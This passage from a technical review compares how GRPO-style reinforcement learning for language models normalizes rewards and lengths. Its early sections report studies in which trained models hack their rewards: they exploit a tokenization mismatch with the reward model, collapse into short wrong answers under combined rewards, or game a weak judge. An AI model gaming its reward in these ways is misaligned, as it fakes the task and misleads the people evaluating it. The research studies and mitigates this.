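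Tian and colleagues tested STAR-GRPO on two kinds of reward hacking. In one test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct could raise its reward score by exploiting a mismatch between how the policy and the reward model represent text. The same reward model also produced a second score from properly converted text. Ordinary GRPO trained on the exploitable score raised it from −1.9 to 9.6, and responses grew to the 2,048-token limit. STAR-GRPO raised the score on properly converted text from 3.1 to 4.9, while the exploitable score ended at −0.6.

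That comparison is weak evidence about the baseline, because STAR-GRPO also trained on the properly converted score, which removed the incentive to exploit the mismatch. Average reliability stayed above 0.98, so the weights had almost no effect on most responses.

The other test used the same training score for both methods. Qwen3-4B answered medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers against lists of criteria. STAR-GRPO got its second score from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which judged the answers without the lists. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training, graded the test answers.

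STAR-GRPO scored higher than GRPO with the independent judge (0.317 vs. 0.271) but slightly lower with the training judge (0.549 vs. 0.564). The share of criteria that only the training judge credited fell from 24.6% to 22.0%. This is better evidence for the method, but STAR-GRPO also had information from an extra judge. A GRPO run on the average of the two training scores would help show how much of the gain came from changing the normalization.

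### Hacking with several combined rewards

Combining rewards can lead to hacking even if each one measures something useful. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, October 2026) studies a reward for correctness added to a second reward that is easier to earn, such as one for short answers. When the two have equal weights, a short wrong answer earns as much as a long correct one, and the policy can produce the short answer more reliably.

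Their simplified model has one action that always earns the easy reward, another that usually earns the correctness reward, and a third that earns nothing. They prove that, with equal weights, the average updates of GRPO, GRPO without scaling, and exact policy gradient all lead to the easy action. In one calculation with groups of eight, the policy started with a 45% chance of choosing the correctness-seeking action and a 5% chance of choosing the easy one. The correctness-seeking action became more likely at first, but the easy action eventually reached a probability of 99%, after 10,235 steps with scaling and 22,445 without.

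The researchers then trained language models for 500 steps on mathematics and programming. The table gives pass@4 in percent for Qwen3-4B. The last column is for their own method, which gives the second reward only to correct answers.

| Second reward | Correctness only | Sum, GRPO | Sum, Dr. GRPO | Second reward only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 63.4 | 22.0 | 21.2 | 58.1 |
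| Superficial property of the answer | 63.4 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 63.2 |
| Fast program | 59.3 | 35.0 | 39.1 | 59.5 |
| Speed no correct program reaches | 59.3 | 10.8 | 7.5 | 58.5 |

Dr. GRPO did not prevent the collapse. Across these four settings and the same four with Qwen3-1.7B, it scored slightly higher than GRPO in five and slightly lower in three. With Llama models and a reward for short answers, GRPO collapsed into bare guesses on the 3-billion-parameter model while Dr. GRPO kept much of its accuracy, but the reverse happened on the 8-billion-parameter model.

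None of these studies isolates normalization as a cause of more hacking in a large model. This comparison comes closest, but Dr. GRPO also drops length normalization, and length normalization gives extra weight to each token of a short exploit. Scores at the end of training also cannot show whether scaling made the collapse happen sooner. A direct test would train on the same faulty reward with and without scaling, match the average size of the updates, and record how quickly the exploit spread.

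When rewards have unequal weights, scaling can change more than the speed of training. If no response in a group is correct, only the easy reward varies, and scaling cancels its weight, as it does for the near-tied rewards in the previous section. Li and colleagues analyzed the case where no response can earn both rewards. If correctness-seeking responses succeed 30% of the time, training without scaling favors correctness as long as the easy reward has less than 30% of the correctness reward's weight. With scaling, a policy that initially favors the easy action continues to favor it even when the easy reward has a thousandth of the correctness reward's weight.

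Scaling can also help in this model. When correctness-seeking responses succeed 90% of the time, GRPO favors correctness as long as the easy reward has a smaller weight than correctness, while training without scaling requires the easy reward's weight to be below 90% of the correctness weight. The language-model experiments used Dr. GRPO only with equal weights, so they did not test this exception directly.

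### Errors that do little harm

Some reward errors barely affect training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors by how they affect progress on the true reward. If the current average reward is 0.6 and a wrong answer receives 0.3 instead of 0, its advantage is still negative, so training will usually make it less likely. Errors on very unlikely responses also have little effect when gradients are exact and unscaled, because each response's contribution to the gradient is proportional to its probability.

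This is compatible with the lone exploit's large advantage because most groups contain no exploit. In groups of 16, scaling strengthens the average push toward a very rare response by at most a factor of about four. The guarantee also covers only a limited amount of training. To keep the effect small, the exploit's initial probability must be exponentially smaller for longer runs, so an exploit that is harmless in a short run may spread in a longer one.

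Some reward errors can help training. Shang and colleagues prove that a response with a middling reward can gain probability and stall training for an arbitrarily long time if it is initially more likely than the best response. Scoring that response too low can speed up progress. For the same reason, partial credit can slow learning when the policy produces partly correct answers much more often than fully correct ones. Their theorems cover one prompt and a simple kind of policy, but they also found these effects of partial credit in experiments with language models.

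Random errors can be tolerable even when they are common. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems and sometimes reversed every test result in a group. At error rates up to 20%, the average validation reward late in training was within 1 percentage point of the 89.0% reached with accurate rewards. At 30%, it was 2 points below. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At a 20% error rate, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

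Reversing every reward in a group changes the sign of each advantage but not its size, so with an error rate of 30%, the average update is still $0.7-0.3=0.4$ times the correct one. Reversing the rewards of individual responses did more damage. At an error rate of 10%, the best validation reward was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% when the reversals affected whole groups. Individual errors can mark a single response as a success in a group where every response failed, and scaling then amplifies that false success.

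Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a question came up, so the policy had no consistent flaw to exploit. They also replaced the tests with judge models, whose errors can be persistent. With a judge of about 30 billion parameters, the policy reached 87.1% on the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong ones.

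## Controlled comparisons across tasks and model sizes

Most of the experiments so far looked for a particular side effect, such as longer wrong answers or overconfident forecasts. Others tested whether the scaling and the length divisor make models more or less accurate in general, and their results disagree. In *Part I*, training on easy problems went better without the standard deviation. Ge and colleagues, who defend the scaling as an adaptive step size, found that it helped a small model but made no clear difference on problems that a larger model had mostly solved. In *GAGPO*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained agents that did much worse without normalization. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) saw hardly any difference in much longer runs. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, attributed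 the differences between variants to random seeds.

| Study | Model | Training tasks | Training length | Seeds | Result of dropping the scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Part I*, August 2025 | Qwen3, 4B and 8B | 5,000 easy or hard math problems | Up to 500 steps | 1 | Better on easy problems, similar on hard ones |
| Khatri and colleagues, October 2025 | 8B | About 52,000 math problems | 3,500 GPU-hours or more | 3 runs of the final recipe, to estimate error | Similar |
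| Ge and colleagues, January 2026 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K, in an easy and a hard set | 500 steps | 3 | 2 to 4 points lower |
| The same | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 256 MATH problems, 68% already solved | 500 steps | 3 | No clear difference |
| The same | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Harder MATH problems | 400 steps | 1 | About 6 points lower |
| Zhu and colleagues, May 2026 | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 1.5B and 7B | Household and shopping tasks | 160 steps | 3 | 9 to 15 points lower with no normalization at all |
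| Hou, October 2026 | OLMo-2 1B | 6,400 GSM8K problems | 80 steps | 2 | 0.3 and 1.8 points higher with Dr. GRPO |

### Easy problems and batch-wide scaling

*Part I* attributes its result to nearly uniform rewards. On the easy problems, the policy soon answered most questions correctly, and the standard deviation of the rewards fell. Dividing by this small number enlarged the updates and made training unstable. On the hard problems, the rewards still varied, and training worked about equally well with or without the division.

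But the experiment provides little evidence about how GRPO weights hard and easy questions. According to the results caption, the researchers removed the standard deviation from normalization over the whole batch, which does not affect the relative weights of questions. The formula for the unscaled version also subtracts the group mean, so the baseline may have changed at the same time.

Another, more relevant test in *Part I* kept the group mean as the baseline and compared dividing by the group's standard deviation with dividing by the batch's. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation did better on both base models, with both easy and hard problems. *Part I* attributes this to the larger divisor, which restrains the updates. For example, if the policy solves half the questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3 within each large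 group and 0.5 across the batch. Dividing by 0.3 instead of 0.5 makes every update 1.67 times as large but doesn't change the questions' relative weights.

Ge and colleagues got the opposite ranking with their 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the hard GSM8K set, it reached 87.1% when they scaled by the group's standard deviation, 85.3% when they scaled by the batch's, and 84.2% without scaling. Their evidence is stronger because they used three seeds and tried five learning rates for each rule. They reported every rule at the learning rate that worked best without scaling, which if anything favors the unscaled runs. But they trained small add-on matrices (LoRA) rather than all of the model's parameters, and the two studies used different models and problems, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

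### Gaps that open and close during training

Two rules can lead to the same final accuracy at different speeds. Khatri and colleagues describe progress with a curve that relates the pass rate $R_C$ on held-out problems to the compute $C$ spent on training:

$$R_C-R_0=\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling. The pass rate has made half of its eventual gain when $C=C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

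Suppose two rules have the same ceiling and $B=2$, but one reaches its midpoint after 1,000 GPU-hours and the other after 1,500. They will have made 8% and 4% of their eventual gain after 300 GPU-hours, 59% and 39% after 1,200, and 99% and 98% after 10,000. A researcher who stops at 1,200 GPU-hours will therefore report a large difference that would be almost absent much earlier or later in training.

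The 1.5-billion-parameter runs followed this pattern. On the hard set, scaled and unscaled training overlapped for the first 100 steps. Scaled training then led by about 7 points at step 300 and about 3 at step 500. Ge and colleagues attribute the early overlap to the small number of useful groups. In their account, many groups were all correct or all wrong, and the mixed ones had similar success rates, so dividing by the standard deviation scaled them by similar amounts.

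Hou stopped at 80 steps, which may be too early for such a gap to open, since the paper says every variant was "still moving". The four variants were GRPO with a constant length divisor, Dr. GRPO, a version that reinforced only above-average responses, and MaxRL. Their average accuracies ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, while two seeds of the same variant differed by at most 1.8 points. The difference between the best and worst variants is therefore probably more than seed noise, although the abstract describes all of them as within it. The comparison between Dr. GRPO and ordinary GRPO is less certain, because Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4%, against 52.6% in a single GRPO run.

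Khatri and colleagues compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the batch's, and not dividing at all, and found that all three performed similarly. They then combined their preferred settings into a recipe, ScaleRL, and ran it for up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Three independent runs gave an error margin of 0.02 for the performance ceiling, so a difference of one or two percentage points between normalization rules could go unnoticed.

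### Limits on reweighting with 0/1 rewards

With 0/1 rewards, group size limits how much scaling can reweight questions. A group of eight with one correct response has a standard deviation of 0.33, and an evenly split group has 0.5. Ge and colleagues point out that scaling can therefore give one mixed group at most 1.5 times the weight of another. With 16 responses, the limit is about 2.1.

Their larger model had even less to gain because it could already solve 68% of its training problems, so relatively few questions produced mixed groups, and those had similar success rates. Final accuracy on the training problems was 85.9% when normalizing by the group's standard deviation, 85.4% when normalizing by the batch's and 86.1% with neither. Each figure had a standard deviation of 0.6 points across seeds. IS-GRPO, which samples questions in proportion to their estimated standard deviation, reached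 87.1% because it stopped sampling solved problems.

On the AMC competition problems, which are harder, the same model scored about 6 points higher with scaling than without it. This agrees with the paper's prediction that scaling helps when many questions of varied difficulty remain unsolved, but the result comes from one seed and a small test.

Graded rewards have no such limit. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with and without scaling on two simulated control tasks, at three lengths each. Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by at most 0.003 in five of the six settings. In the sixth, a pendulum task with 25 actions per attempt, scaling hurt performance. Late in training, groups near the top of the range had standard deviations 657 times as large as groups near the bottom. Performance suffered because scaling gave equal weight to starting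 positions where the attempts barely differed and those with the most left to learn.

Standard deviations varied even more in the five-action version, but training with only four attempts per update came within 0.001 of the large-batch score, so the wasted weight did no harm. Unequal scaling seems to matter when the task is still hard enough for the noise to slow learning.

### Agents without normalization

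The largest losses come from the agents that Zhu and colleagues trained on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online store. Their method, GAGPO, gives each step of an attempt its own advantage. It first estimates the value $\bar V(s)$ of a situation $s$ by averaging the later rewards from every visit to it in the group, with more distant rewards counting for less. It then computes how much a step improved the agent's prospects:

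$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma\,\bar V(s_{t+1})-\bar V(s_t)$$

The discount $\gamma$ is 0.95. A step's advantage is its own $\delta_t$ plus a shrinking share of the $\delta$ values from later steps. GAGPO then subtracts the mean advantage of all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with three versions of that last operation.

| Normalization | Household, 1.5B | Shopping, 1.5B | Household, 7B | Shopping, 7B |
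|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the group | 93.5 | 78.1 | 95.6 | 77.5 |
| Over the batch | 90.9 | 75.2 | 92.3 | 76.6 |
| None | 84.7 | 62.8 | 85.6 | 68.1 |

Removing normalization lowered performance more than any of the five other changes Zhu and colleagues tried. But batch normalization, which applies the same shift and scale to every task, recovered at least two thirds of the lost performance in every column. Most of the benefit therefore came from the common shift and scale, and normalizing each group separately added 1 to 3 points. In the two shopping columns, that gain is within the variation between seeds.

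The balance between the reward and the penalty on drift from the reference model may explain part of the loss. Zhu and colleagues kept the penalty's coefficient at 0.01 in all runs. If typical advantages were a tenth as large without the division, the same penalty would count ten times as much relative to the reward, while larger advantages would make it count less. Adjusting the coefficient and the learning rate for the unnormalized run would show how much of the loss remains. The same caution applies to NVIDIA's unscaled tool-calling runs.

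### Learning rates and the Adam optimizer

Dividing 0/1 rewards by their standard deviation at least doubles the advantages, but Adam removes much of the resulting difference in step size between runs at the same learning rate. Many of these experiments used some form of Adam, which divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Multiplying every gradient by 2 doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the step stays the same.

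Adam cannot remove differences between questions. Suppose one question's gradient is $g_1$ and another's is $g_2$, and scaling multiplies them by 2 and 3:

$$2g_1+3g_2=2\,(g_1+1.5\,g_2)$$

Adam cancels the 2 outside the bracket but leaves the 1.5 inside it. So multiplying unscaled advantages by a constant often changes little, while dividing them by the group's standard deviation instead of the batch's can change the direction of the update.

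Adam also takes time to cancel a change in gradient scale during training. With common settings, its average of the gradient covers roughly the last 10 steps, and its average of the squared gradient covers up to about 1,000. If gradients double in size at step 250 and keep pointing the same way, the steps at step 280 are still about 1.7 times as long as those before the change. When a policy quickly masters easy problems, the batch's standard deviation shrinks, which enlarges the scaled gradients. This could produce the instability that *Part I* describes, even though Adam eventually adjusts.

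The learning rate still matters far more than the choice between most of these rules. When Hou trained ordinary GRPO at three rates, accuracy after 80 steps was 45.4% at $3\times10^{-6}$, 52.6% at $10^{-5}$ and 37.2% at $3\times10^{-5}$. At the highest rate, accuracy had peaked at 47.8% before falling. A rate about three times too low reduced accuracy by 7 points and one about three times too high reduced it by 15, while the best and worst variants differed by 4. If the rules have different best rates, testing them all at one rate could easily reverse their order.

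Other parts of the setup matter as much as normalization. Hou's untrained model solved 0.08% of test problems when the prompt contained no examples and 18.3% when it contained three, so without examples almost every group would have had zero reward variance. Khatri and colleagues computed the model's last layer at higher numerical precision to reduce the mismatch between sampling and training software. In their early runs, this raised the performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a larger change than any rule for scaling advantages produced.

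### Base and instruction-tuned models

The effect of the length divisor depends on the starting model. *Part I* trained Qwen3-8B-Base and the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B with the loss either weighted equally across all tokens or averaged within each response, as in GRPO. The base model learned faster and reached a higher peak with equal token weights, especially on hard problems. The tuned model usually did better with GRPO's averaging. *Part I* suggests that tuned models already reason consistently and don't need equal token weights.

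Differences in response length may also explain why the two studies disagree. Nohara and colleagues found GRPO's averaging unstable only for the model whose response lengths varied more. If Qwen3-8B's responses varied less in length than the base model's, the two studies would agree. Training raised the tuned model's accuracy by only about 2%, so there was little room for either rule to help it.

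Equal token weights do not always suit base models, though. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-1.7B-Base ended with lower accuracy under equal weights than under GRPO's averaging on both training sets. Khatri and colleagues compared averaging within each response, over all tokens in a question's group, and over all tokens in the batch. Averaging over the group's tokens gave the highest performance ceiling in their early runs. After longer runs, they concluded that the averaging method mainly affects how efficiently training uses compute.

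Their setup may also have reduced the effect of the divisor. They interrupted responses whose reasoning grew too long and told the model to give its final answer, which limits how much response lengths can vary.

### Learned critics and group means

The baseline can matter more than the divisor when each update uses few responses. Wei and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO on mathematics at batch sizes from 4 to 4,096. They trained Qwen2.5-3B for 400 steps on 10,000 problems, with three seeds.

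PPO's critic can serve only as a baseline. It can also replace part of the final reward with its prediction of how an unfinished response will turn out, which is called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping reduces noise, but the critic's errors bias the update. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping |
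|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 41.5 |
| 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 44.3 |
| 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.2 |
| 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 47.9 |
| 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.1 |

Wei and colleagues explain the change in ranking with two quantities. The alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between a method's average update and the true gradient, and is 1 if they point the same way. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of a single response's contribution divided by the squared length of the average update. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine between the actual update and the true gradient is approximately

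$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

Suppose PPO has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=500$, and GRPO has $c=0.95$ and $\nu=2{,}000$. With 64 responses, the expected cosine is 0.27 for PPO and 0.17 for GRPO. With 16,384 responses, it is 0.79 for PPO and 0.90 for GRPO. The two cosines are equal at about 3,160 responses. A larger batch reduces noise but does not correct errors in the direction of the average update.

In simulated control tasks, where both quantities could be measured, the noise scale was larger for longer tasks. The benefit of a critic also lasted to larger batch sizes for language-model agents that used a command line. With 128 attempts per update, Qwen3.5-4B, trained for 200 steps with one seed, averaged 29.1% on two test sets with GRPO and 32.0% to 33.8% with PPO. With 2,048 attempts, all the methods scored between 38.5% and 39.1%. PPO at the smallest batch size matched GRPO at 512 attempts while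 using about a quarter of the compute (91 GPU-hours instead of 342). At 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute.

These results show a practical limit to the proof by Zhou and colleagues that GRPO matches an ideal critic given enough samples. However, they do not isolate the effect of the baseline, because GRPO divided by each group's standard deviation while PPO normalized over the batch. The methods also sampled differently. At a batch size of 4, GRPO used two responses to each of two problems, and PPO used one response to each of four. The mathematics critic could also read the reference solution, although a critic without it scored within 0.9 points on the validation problems.

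### Effects that accuracy does not measure

Models trained with different normalization or baseline rules can be equally accurate and still behave differently. The forecasters trained with GRPO were overconfident but about as accurate as the well-calibrated ones, and Bai and colleagues' web agents differed more in how much they wrote than in how many tasks they solved.

The comparisons here mostly rank the rules by accuracy, pass rate or task success. Zhu and colleagues also measured how many steps their agents took, but only for the complete method and two competitors, not for the versions without normalization. If two rules produce equal accuracy, a developer therefore still can't conclude that they are interchangeable. Checking that would require also recording response length, calibration and style in the same runs.

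### Published recipes

Developers have not settled on one combination. The table lists choices described in technical reports and papers, including those for two models that other companies built from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi models.

| Date | Developer and model or recipe | Treatment of rewards and length |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | DeepSeek, DeepSeekMath | Group mean and standard deviation, average within each response |
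| January 2025 | DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Group mean and standard deviation, no length divisor in the printed objective |
| March 2025 | Yu and colleagues, DAPO | Group mean and standard deviation, equal token weights, zero-variance groups replaced |
| 2025 | Mistral, Magistral | Standard deviation of the batch |
| August 2025 | *Part I*, Lite PPO | Group mean, standard deviation of the batch, equal token weights |
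| October 2025 | Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL | Group mean, standard deviation of the batch, average over the tokens in each group, zero-variance groups dropped |
| 2026 | Cursor, Composer 2, from Kimi K2.5 | No standard-deviation scaling or length divisor, separate rewards for brevity and style |
| 2026 | Cognition, SWE-2, from Kimi K3 | Length-weighted baseline |

The Magistral entry comes from Khatri and colleagues, who also describe how some developers control length outside the loss formula. The Qwen3 and GLM vision model teams cut off overlong reasoning, and the Kimi team penalized long responses.

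Of the four listed recipes from after March 2025 that specify how they scale rewards, three divide by the batch's standard deviation and Composer 2 doesn't divide at all. Both choices avoid giving extra weight to groups whose rewards barely differ. Khatri and colleagues chose the batch's standard deviation because it was theoretically sound and did marginally better in their tests. In *Part I*, Lite PPO, which combines this divisor with equal token weights, outperformed both GRPO and DAPO on Qwen3 base models. GRPO and DAPO differ from Lite PPO in several other ways, so the result supports the combination but doesn't show how much the divisor contributed.
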